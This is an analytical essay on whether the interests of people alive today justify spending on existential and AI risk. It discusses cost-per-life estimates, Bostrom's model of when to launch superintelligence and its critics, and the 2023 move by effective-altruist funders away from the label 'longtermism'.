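Longtermists could try to raise that figure by persuading people. In one survey, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they also told people to suppose that future life would be much better than ours. These results show that opinions can shift, but not how much anyone would pay.

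Shulman and Thornley also claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. One of their reasons is that each safety measure makes the others less useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10 per cent chance that an escaped virus ends civilisation, for a combined risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories halve the first chance and cut the combined risk by 0.5 percentage points. If wastewater monitoring then halves the second, it cuts the combined risk by only another 0.25 points. The principle is sound, but these numbers are invented, and "almost as much" remains a judgement. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that they place real projects on their graph by guesswork.

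Their last proposal responds to critics who fear rule by a small elite. They ask longtermists to commit to this standard in politics, and not to lobby in private for more once governments have met it. Voters' willingness to pay would then limit what longtermists could do with public money. The commitment wouldn't affect foundations, which can build refuges without anyone's permission.

### Ord's objections

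Ord, whose risk estimates the analysis uses, welcomed the project but thought it proved less than claimed. He pointed out that Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States, and he believed it values a statistical life at about a fifth as much. The same programme would therefore benefit Britain by one twenty-fifth of $646 billion, or $26 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. Even on the generous assumptions, the benefit would be about $320 billion, so Britain would roughly break even on the unrounded cost. Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that a case relying on them is weaker.

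He also objected that the analysis assesses the programme only as a whole. Suppose the best $200 billion of it produced three-quarters of the benefit. That half would be worth about $485 billion and the other half only about $160 billion, so a careful government would fund the first and drop the second. Thornley agreed that this matters, and added the more generous estimate partly in response. With benefits 20 times the costs, he thought, each part would plausibly pass a cost-benefit test by itself. This is a fair answer for anyone who believes the 0.5-point reduction, but the argument for the whole programme then depends on that figure rather than on the cautious one.

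Ord also worried that officials distrust speculative numbers. Thornley said that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But a finance ministry may doubt that the estimates are unbiased, since most of the people who make them chose to work on these risks because they find them alarming.

Ord and Thornley disagreed most about democracy. Shulman and Thornley call an extreme longtermist policy "democratically unacceptable". Ord thought this wrongly suggested that speaking up for future people is somehow tainted. He said that we elect leaders partly for their moral judgement, and that we admire those who went ahead of public opinion, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley denied suggesting this and said he wanted longtermists to make their case to the public. He objected only to governments imposing heavy burdens far beyond what citizens would willingly bear.

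Ord didn't accept that longtermism overshoots, either. He argued that you can give future people equal weight and still limit the sacrifices a government may force on anyone. His book suggests a hundredfold increase in the world's spending on existential risk, from under 0.001 per cent of world income, with 1 per cent as a possible long-term goal. Thornley replied that only the best-known argument overshoots, which relies on adding up enormous numbers of future lives. Milder arguments avoid the problem, but a treasury can't use them to work out how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars.

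Ord shows that longtermists can stop short of extreme demands without being inconsistent. But Thornley is right that a budget needs a stopping rule, and that Ord doesn't derive his 1 per cent from one.

### The comparison with malaria nets

A programme can pass the US government's test and still be far from the best use of a donation. The government will spend $7 million to save an American life, while malaria nets save a life for about $4,000. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their programme saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. On their preferred figure for the reduction in risk, the cost falls to $16,000 per life. So a donor who cares equally about everyone alive should still buy nets. The AI portion alone might do better, but to match nets, its $10 billion would have to deliver half of the 0.1-point reduction they assume for the whole programme.

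In August 2022, Eli Lifland tested the present-people case against the best alternatives a donor could choose. He counted only people alive now and roughly estimated what it costs to save one human life or do something equally good.

| Kind of work | Lifland's estimate per life |
|---|---|
| AI safety | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
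| Global health, such as malaria nets | $4,500 |

Lifland treated the whole list as a rough tie because he thought most of the figures could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. AI safety comes out 12 times as good as nets, which at first sight supports Alexander and Nanda, but a gap of that size is within the error he allowed for. He concluded that you may have to care about future people to put existential risk clearly first.

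The workings explain his caution. For AI he supposed that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 0.10 × 0.01) = $375 per life

For pandemics he began with a published estimate that spending $250 billion would remove 1 per cent of a 3 per cent risk, which comes to about $104,000 per life saved. The researchers called their estimate conservative, so he divided the cost per life by roughly 100 to reach $1,000. For nuclear war he assumed that the same proportional cut in risk would cost $25 billion. His $1,000 figure for pandemics implies a price of only $2.5 billion for such a cut, and at that price nuclear work would have cost $125 per life saved and ranked first. The animal figure is just as rough, because it depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's.

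Several readers thought he had overstated the case for reducing existential risk. One argued that the first billion dollars does far more than later billions, and that an extra donation might now do 10 to 100 times less good. That would raise the price for AI safety to between $3,750 and $37,500, and nets would probably be more cost-effective. Another noted that many people alive today will have died of other causes before a disaster late in the century.

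Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, had counted years of life for this reason. If everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left would lose 247 billion years in total. Lewis spread a 1 per cent risk of extinction evenly over the century and got an average cost of about $9,200 per year of life saved. Many rich countries' health services would consider that good value. But spending $4,000 on bed nets to save a child who lives another 60 years costs only about $67 per year of life.

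Lifland's $375 is less than $12 for each year of life, so two people using the same basic method reached prices that differ by a factor of about 800. They and the readers who corrected them disagreed about the probability of disaster, how much of that probability money can remove, and how much money that takes, but not about ethics. The table below keeps AI safety spending fixed at $3 billion and varies the other two.

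| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Share of that risk removed | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $375 |
| 10% | 0.1% | $3,750 |
| 1% | 1% | $3,750 |
| 1% | 0.1% | $37,500 |

To match bed nets in lives saved per dollar, the $3 billion has to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.01 percentage points. Alexander's calculation has the same break-even rate. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which the best health charities could save for $30 million, and he thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably buy a much better chance. Lifland didn't find that obvious. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI safety, saving a life would cost $12,500, about three times as much as through those charities, and Alexander would be wrong.

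Yglesias replied to Lifland that prioritising is "a little bit fake". He gives 10 per cent of his subscription revenue to global health and writes about AI whenever he has something useful to say, and neither interferes with the other. He also noted that effective altruists' new money for catastrophic risks had come on top of their global health spending rather than replacing it. Lifland accepted that a columnist can do both but replied that someone choosing a career can't take both jobs, and Yglesias agreed. Yglesias's point about money held only while total funding was growing, and some of that growth came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed a few months later.

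### Shorter timelines and newer estimates

Early versions of the argument from the interests of people alive today spread the danger from AI over about a century. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats it as a single danger that arrives in about ten years, and also tries periods from 5 to 20 years.

Shorter timelines strengthen the case because more people alive today would still be alive when disaster struck. By Lewis's averages, someone who is 38 today would lose about 22 years of life to a disaster ten years from now, but would die before one 40 years from now. If all of Ord's 10 per cent risk from AI came in the next decade, a programme that removed a hundredth of it would reduce risk by about as much as Shulman and Thornley assume their entire $400 billion would.

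But a shorter period also leaves less time to act. When Jones cuts the period from ten years to five, the recommended annual spending in his model rises slightly, but it removes only 44 per cent of the avoidable risk instead of 67 per cent.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives no weight to future generations in his main results. He starts by assuming a 1 per cent risk, of which spending could remove at most half, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of that avoidable part. Since nobody knows the true values, he also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent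 of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that even a 1 per cent risk would justify large measures.

That budget is over 300 times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI, and Jones's own figures don't seem to support it at a risk of 1 per cent. He puts GDP at about $85,000 a person and the value of a life at $10 million. One per cent of GDP for ten years would cost:

0.01 × $85,000 × 10 = $8,500 per person

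On his starting assumptions, this lowers the risk by about 0.034 percentage points, which is worth:

0.00034 × $10 million = $3,400 per person

Jones's model appears to mistakenly compare ten years of spending with a life valued in single years of income. At a risk of 5 per cent, however, the same spending would bring a benefit of about $17,000 a person and would be well worth it. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. So his recommendation is reasonable for someone who trusts the survey, or who thinks spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes.

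Other forecasters give much lower numbers. A passage from Alexander's blog, collected in a wiki entry called *Toby Ord*, compares Ord's estimate of about 16 per cent for extinction by 2100 with the results of a forecasting tournament. Ord's figure was 2.5 times that of the specialists who took part and 16 times that of the "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. If we divide Shulman and Thornley's 1.85 per cent by 16, their programme would have to eliminate more than four-fifths of all the risk to achieve its 0.1-point reduction. (The match is rough, since they count any disaster that kills five billion people and the tournament figure is for extinction.)

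Even the higher estimates are more useful for justifying government programmes than for helping donors choose between causes. Under Jones's method, spending rises until saving one more American life costs millions of dollars. A donor comparing AI safety with bed nets would stop funding AI safety long before that point.

### What "existential" adds

An existential catastrophe is by definition a loss of humanity's long-term potential, but Alexander contrasted "existential risk" with "longtermism" as though only the second were about the distant future. Someone who doesn't care about humanity's long-term potential has no reason to treat existential catastrophes as a special class, and should care instead about how many living people a disaster would kill or harm.

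This changes which disasters matter most. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a discussion of a paper by Alexandrie and Eden, uses the comparison to show that, if we count only the present generation, the first war does almost as much harm as the second. Parfit thought the step from the first war to the second was worse than the step from peace to the first war, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing.

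Counting only the interests of people alive today raises the priority of nuclear war relative to engineered pandemics. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent, against 3 per cent for engineered pandemics, so longtermists usually rank it far lower. But he puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. If such a war killed five billion people, that would mean 250 million expected deaths. A 3 per cent chance of a pandemic that killed all eight billion would mean 240 million, so the two dangers are about equally bad for people alive today.

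An argument based only on the interests of people alive today also leaves out harms that longtermists take very seriously. Permanent technological stagnation, which Bostrom counted as an existential catastrophe in 2002, need not make anyone alive today worse off. A dictatorship that used AI to entrench itself forever would oppress people alive today, but only their suffering during their own lifetimes would count. By this argument, a regime that lasted a million years would be hardly worse than one that lasted eighty.

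In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill argued against relying on the fear of extinction. He thinks a large share of the future's expected value could be lost even if humans keep control of AI, because whoever controls it may lock in bad values. Funders who want to prevent such lock-in for the sake of later centuries, or to build refuges for a few thousand survivors, still need an argument about people who don't yet exist.

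## When concern for living people recommends something different

MacAskill had warned that people who work on AI risk because they fear for their own lives might come to want AI built faster. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered only people who already exist and asked when it would be best for them to launch superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human). He concluded that the best time was often soon, even when the launch might kill everyone.

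This shocked some readers, because Bostrom's earlier work had done much to make extinction a central concern. But he had said for years that the interests of living people might favour speed. He allowed for this in the 2003 paper that Torres quoted. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his 2014 book, also includes the point that people alive today may die within the century and that advanced technology might save them.

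### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of the AI race often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong, because someone who refuses to play roulette walks away healthy, while everyone alive today will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, she may have several months to live. The operation could kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying first.

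His simplest model offers only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, he supposes that new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death where it is for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, at about 0.07 per cent a year. One divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400, so people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. Where x is the probability of that, launching raises life expectancy if:

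(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

So a launch with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone would still lengthen the average life. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

The model also assumes that everybody gets the new medicine. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got it. Average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to about 0.001 per cent.

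### What each refinement changes

Bostrom next considers delaying the launch, as a patient might postpone surgery, while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year removes 2 percentage points of risk. But in his model 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each of them had an 80 per cent chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by 2 points. These effects nearly cancel, and the best time to launch is after eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year removes 5 points of risk, while deaths during that year offset only 1.25 points of the gain, and it is worth waiting more than nine years.

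Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if it moves very fast. The longest waits are justified when the danger is great and the research makes slow but real progress.

Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time, so each row of the table includes the assumptions of the rows above it. The table shows how long it is best to wait when risk falls by a tenth each year.

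| Assumption added | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research reduces the risk | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while a better quality of life favours launching sooner. The last row reflects how few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Even on these more cautious assumptions, someone who started with a 50 per cent risk would wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

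Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the system they are worried about, which can favour reaching that system quickly and then pausing before deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario the system is five years away, and until then risk falls by 5 per cent a year. Once the system exists, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year, after which progress slows again. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause before deployment is about nine months. If somebody could speed up development, it would be better still to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years.

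Giving priority to the worse off usually favours launching AI earlier. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from taking the risk, and many of them can't wait for it to fall. The exception is the view that living beyond about seventy adds little to a life, which favours the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects that view. Critics accuse longtermists of neglecting the poor, but here concern for the poor is a reason to build AI faster. It is a good reason only if the poor would get the treatment, and Bostrom leaves most questions about who benefits outside his analysis.

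He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. A pause might come too early, drive research into military or secret programmes, or become a permanent ban. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to work on safety, since that pause would end when a competitor catches up.

### One ten-year pause, two verdicts

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that if we care about everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. His two papers can therefore support opposite choices in the same situation.

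Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction and that a ten-year pause would lower this to 4 per cent. In Bostrom's 2026 model, about 78 per cent of the people alive today would survive the pause, and the average person would live 8.8 years of it. Before any discounting, their life expectancy is:

Launch now: 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 years

Pause first: 8.8 + (0.779 × 0.96 × 1,400) ≈ 1,056 years

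The pause costs the average living person about 274 years, so by this standard it is a terrible idea.

Suppose we count everyone who might ever live, and humanity would last another billion years after a successful launch. One percentage point of extra safety would add ten million years to humanity's expected future, about a million times the ten years lost to the pause. With a steady population, the gain would exceed the loss as long as humanity had more than about 1,000 years left.

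Other dangers could reverse the second verdict. If superintelligence would protect humanity from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, a pause leaves us exposed to them for ten more years. Ord's estimates for those two risks come to about 0.3 per cent a decade, which is less than the 1 percentage point gained, so the pause is still the better choice. It would not be if the figure were much above 1 per cent. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

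The verdict for living people is also less secure than it looks, because Bostrom's model overstates near-term deaths. It implies that 2.5 per cent of eight billion people, or 200 million, die each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people with 40 years left will not die this decade. At the actual rate, roughly 8 per cent of people would die during the pause, and life expectancy with the pause would be about 1,250 years, which is still less than 1,330.

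But suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, reaching 7 per cent after the pause. Launching now gives people 1,120 years. Pausing gives them 1,023 years at Bostrom's death rate and about 1,210 at the actual one. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but correcting this one makes the pause the better choice.

### What living people want besides longer lives

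Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out much of what living people care about. They want their children to have happy lives, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Another commenter pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to justify risking humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

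Bostrom answered that he had considered people's concern for their families. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That is plausible for living relatives, but the wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because hardly anyone wants the opposite. Bostrom agreed that this wish belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had "(lamely) set aside for possible future work".

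Even a modest concern for later generations can change the advice substantially. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model and supposed that living people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the recommended launch moves from eight months to 11 years away. The risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent, and the average person can still expect about 1,000 years of life. But that tenth is an average. In the model, about a quarter of the people alive today die during the 11 years and get none of the benefit, so the old and the sick make most of the sacrifice.

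The commenter chose a tenth as an illustration, and others disagreed about how much people would really give up. One noted that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and that almost any politician would be horrified if the whole world became infertile, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Another replied that birth rates are falling, politics is mostly about people alive today, and respondents in a survey did not find extinction uniquely bad. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone can think the deaths of eight billion people would be the worst part of extinction and still badly want humanity to carry on.

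Another objection concerns adding up years of life. One commenter compared a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies with a plan to kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. The simple model scores them equally. Most people would find the plan monstrous, yet it would leave survivors to continue the species. Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, not that a 97 per cent risk is "acceptable". His paper nevertheless lists the figure in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He also said that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the plan would leave people with very unequal lives.

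Those replies have some force, but the example shows that counting only living people still allows the reasoning that critics of longtermism dislike. A huge benefit can outweigh a probable disaster, even when the benefit is longer life for people already alive rather than a quadrillion new lives. If the benefit were a million years of life, the simple model's threshold would be 99.996 per cent. Discounting and diminishing returns limit this effect. Bostrom says that with both included, even a lifespan of a billion years would not make an immediate launch best in every realistic case.

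### Consent and deniability

The mathematician Olle Häggström is also wary of the older argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he recalls that in a 2016 book he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking literally Bostrom's longtermist claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. By that figure, the 1-point gain from the pause would be worth at least 100 trillion lives, compared with the 620 million people who would die in ten years at today's rate.

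Häggström finds the new paper more dangerous because the decision is now so close. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests a shockingly elitist attitude. A patient agrees to her own operation, but whoever launches superintelligence makes the decision for everybody. Häggström concedes that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he proposes getting it from a solid majority of the world's population.

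When Kulveit made a similar point, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably decides, but that someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform her choice. This defends doing the calculation but doesn't establish who may act on it. A reader who thinks nobody may gamble with other people's lives without asking them could accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still oppose the launch.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom, by announcing that he will consider only living people, can disown his conclusions whenever they upset anyone. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom should answer for publishing this half of the analysis first, when there may never be time for the other half. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed and forget its assumptions. Bostrom called that "plausible" and said he was not good at staying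 on message.

Bostrom said explicitly that he would not argue that counting only living people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He said it might be one part of a better view, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament, and he thinks it useful to study the parts separately. That is a legitimate way to do philosophy, and the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", states the restriction.

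His wording is less careful than his replies. He presents surgery as the appropriate comparison without adding "if only living people matter". On his website he wrote that it "becomes clear" that we would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but on LessWrong he wrote "becomes plausible". Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprinted the abstract, which mentions a "person-affecting stance", but many readers of an economics blog won't know that this phrase excludes everyone who isn't born yet.

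### Accepting the advice or adding to the values

People who defend work on AI risk only for the sake of people now alive can accept Bostrom's advice. They would have no reason to stop funding safety research that delays nothing, such as the AI research in Shulman and Thornley's programme. If people could live for another 1,400 years, each percentage point of risk removed would be worth 14 years of life to each person now alive, compared with about five months if they had only 40 years left. But this would do little to settle the comparison with malaria nets, because a child saved by a net might live to benefit from the launch too.

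They would have to stop supporting a long pause when the risk is moderate. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, a launch with a 5 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year should go ahead at once. More pessimistic people can still argue for delay. The best wait is 12.5 years if the risk is 80 per cent and falls at the same rate, and nearly 300 years if the risk is 95 per cent and there is almost no progress on safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider disaster almost certain and want a worldwide ban, can therefore make their case without mentioning future generations.

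Defenders who think the risk is lower but still want a long pause can appeal to other things that living people value, such as the survival of humanity or a say in the decision. This keeps the argument close to common sense, but it makes the length of the pause depend on how much people would sacrifice. Someone who would pay $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects might not agree to die a few years before a cure for ageing. Requiring consent doesn't depend on such trade-offs in the same way, though a majority might vote to launch.

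The remaining course is to count future people after all, and a small amount of weight may not be enough. Manheim's proposal gives the whole future the same weight as the present generation. Apply it to the pause that lowers the risk from 5 per cent to 4, with a score of 1 for each if a launch today were certain to succeed. Using Bostrom's death rate, and ignoring the ten years that the future loses:

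Launch now: 0.95 (present) + 0.95 (future) = 1.90

Pause first: 0.75 (present) + 0.96 (future) = 1.71

Launching now is still better than pausing unless the future counts about 20 times as much as everyone alive today. A defender who gives the future that much weight can justify the pause, but must again answer the critics who say that longtermists put people who don't exist ahead of living people.

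## Dropping the word in AI safety and philanthropy

The interests of people alive today are reason enough for a good deal of work on pandemics and AI, though not for everything longtermists want to fund. Donors who pay for that work for this reason don't need to call it longtermism. In 2023 several organisations that had promoted the word replaced it, usually with "global catastrophic risks".

### Who changed names

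Open Philanthropy has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), a Vox interview. An early progress report shows that it used the phrase "global catastrophic risks" before MacAskill coined "longtermism". Later it divided its giving between a "longtermist" and a "near-termist" team. It dropped the "near-termist" label first because, as Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO* explains, the label wrongly suggested that its health work placed no value on future generations. The same piece adds that the health team relied more on evidence and track records, while the longtermist team often worked on problems that lacked much of either.

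Open Philanthropy used the longtermist label until 2023. In January of that year, Karnofsky (2023) still applied it to the organisation's grants in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. By 29 September, *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams* (2023) used the new name. The accompanying careers page described the team as "formerly known as the Longtermism team" and gave no reason for the change.

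| Organisation | Earlier name | Later name | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, main team | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks | 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy, movement-building team | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | 2023 |
| Giving What We Can, cause area | Creating a better future | Reducing global catastrophic risks | 2023 |
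| Longview Philanthropy, public fund | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | November 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy, AI programme | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI | By November 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy as a whole | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | November 2025 |

The last change had little to do with longtermism. When asked whether the new name meant a new relationship with effective altruism, Coefficient Giving answered "Nope" and said its grantmaking strategy hadn't changed either.

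The EA Forum's wiki entry on Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, used to call it "a longtermist grantmaking organization." A newer version describes it as an independent philanthropic adviser for people who want to do the most good possible.

80,000 Hours, the career-advice group that MacAskill co-founded, kept its name but announced in 2025 that it would focus on advanced AI. A forum post, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves simply people working on AI safety.

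Others kept the old terms. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, didn't change its name, and Greaves and her co-editors put "longtermism" in the title of their 2025 book.

### Whether the grants changed

Longview's fund is the easiest to compare, because its grants from before and after the change are public. It launched in August 2022. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* explained that its founders expected longtermism to become "significantly more mainstream" and wanted to give new supporters somewhere to donate. They modeled it on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars in donations a year.

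The first four grants appear in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), and Longview Philanthropy lists the new grants for 2024.

| Purpose | December 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment research | $70,000 | None |
| Biosecurity, mostly research | $60,000 | None |
| General longtermist research | $30,000 | None |
| AI and biosecurity policy, and technical experts for government | None | $1,033,000 |
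| Nuclear risk and US–China dialogue | $15,000 | $260,000 |
| Total | $175,000 | $1,293,000 |

The money moved from research to policy, but the new name probably didn't cause this. More than half of the 2024 total, $733,000, was emergency support for six European groups working on the EU's AI Act, which governments were finishing at the time. The Council on Strategic Risks, which works on nuclear weapons, received a grant in both years.

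The fund did change in one way that fits its new name. In 2022 its remit was to reduce existential and catastrophic risks and to promote "key longtermist ideas". It gave $30,000 to a team at the research group Rethink Priorities that studied, among other things, whether to invest in new longtermist causes. By 2024 the description of the remit no longer mentioned promoting ideas, and a donor who cared only about living people could have approved of every new grant on the list.

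The people closest to the fund said little had changed. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, a review for the charity pledge group Giving What We Can, wrote that the new name and the handover to Longview did "not represent a material change to the fund's grantmaking". Townsend also found no good reason to prefer either this fund or the Long-Term Future Fund over the other, so Giving What We Can split its own catastrophic-risk budget equally between them. Dropping the longtermist label, which the other fund kept, made no difference to where donors' money went.

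The fund's stated purpose changed more slowly than its name. In 2024, Giving What We Can's donor page *Emerging Challenges Fund* still said that the fund would "safeguard the long-term future of humanity" and that donations might free other funders' money for "other longtermist projects". By 2026, Giving What We Can was describing the fund's work as addressing "global security risks from emerging technologies".

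Longview said it was better suited to advising major donors and closed the fund that year. More than 2,000 people had contributed and the fund had granted over $3.5 million, far below GiveWell's scale. In its closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview says it launched the fund so that anyone could support work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies". That describes the grants fairly but leaves out the original plan to serve a growing longtermist movement.

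Open Philanthropy's change of name is harder to test. The renamed team worked on biosecurity and AI, which had been the core of the longtermist portfolio. Its AI governance staff aimed to give away more than $100 million a year. On the 2023 job page, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to be "broadly sympathetic" to the premises of several essays, including Karnofsky's "Most Important Century". That series argues that AI could make this century decisive for the whole future of humanity, which is a longtermist idea. Open Philanthropy also wrote of "protecting the future of human civilization" on the page for its movement-building team, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*.

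### A clearer description or a damaged brand

In a November post in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) listed that year's changes and guessed that public relations explained almost all of them. He found it disorienting that effective altruists had gone from loud enthusiasm for MacAskill's 2022 book to "essentially disowning the word longtermism" while hardly acknowledging the change. He also thought it somewhat deceptive to give one reason for doing something when your real reason is another.

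The timing supports him. The Longtermism Fund changed its name 15 months after it launched, and Sam Bankman-Fried's company had collapsed in between. A 2022 Salon article had also warned readers to be cautious about how longtermists presented themselves, because effective altruists put so much emphasis on marketing and "brand-management".

Claire Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's movement-building programme, gave a different explanation in *EA and Longtermism* (June 2023). She argued that her readers probably overvalued both effective altruism and longtermism as ways of framing their work. Replying to Barnes, she said that people doing outreach often cared mainly about AI or other catastrophes, and used the older terms because they had inherited them. As she came to expect advanced AI sooner, she favoured "global catastrophic risk" more strongly, but she still thought "longtermism" was useful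 in its specific sense.

Zabel shared a draft of her argument in summer 2022, before Bankman-Fried's collapse, so that scandal can't have prompted it. This is good evidence about her own reasons, but the word already had critics by then, and Torres's essays were already a year old. Zabel herself said only that her reasons weren't "mostly" about public relations.

A technical AI safety researcher told Barnes that some people in the field, herself included, had never been longtermists. For them, the new label was accurate, and using it was a way to build a coalition. When Barnes asked whether someone who gave longtermism no weight would do more good by donating to AI safety than to global health or animal welfare, the researcher said yes. Another commenter reported that rough calculations at the Effective Institutions Project, a group that advises on institutional reform, had found catastrophe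 prevention hard to beat even over a ten-year horizon, provided you accept wide uncertainty. If they are right, the label describes what motivates the work. But published estimates of cost per life vary so widely that Barnes could reasonably doubt that they are.

Barnes also thought the new name would shift priorities. If preventing extinction leaves humanity with a mediocre future that achieves 1 per cent of what is possible, moving from there to the best future would be worth 99 times as much as preventing the extinction. That improvement need not involve a catastrophe, so a funder who looks only for catastrophes to prevent would miss it, along with institutional reform and saving money for later philanthropists.

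Open Philanthropy seems to have met a version of this problem in its AI programme. It replaced the name "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" with "Navigating Transformative AI", explaining that the new name better represented the portfolio it intended to build. It could have described some of that work as reducing the risk that humanity misses the best outcomes, but it thought a plainer name would serve readers better. It also preferred to say what it was for rather than what it was against. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes widening the whole movement's work in a similar way, to include the welfare of AI systems and the danger that a few people will use AI to concentrate power.

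Giving What We Can chose the phrase "reducing global catastrophic risks" partly because it was broad. Townsend, who finds longtermism very compelling, was disappointed by the move away from it and agreed that the move had affected priorities. But he denied that public relations had motivated his organisation. He said the phrase was meant to welcome donors with different reasons and could cover recommendations that "only make sense from a longtermist perspective".

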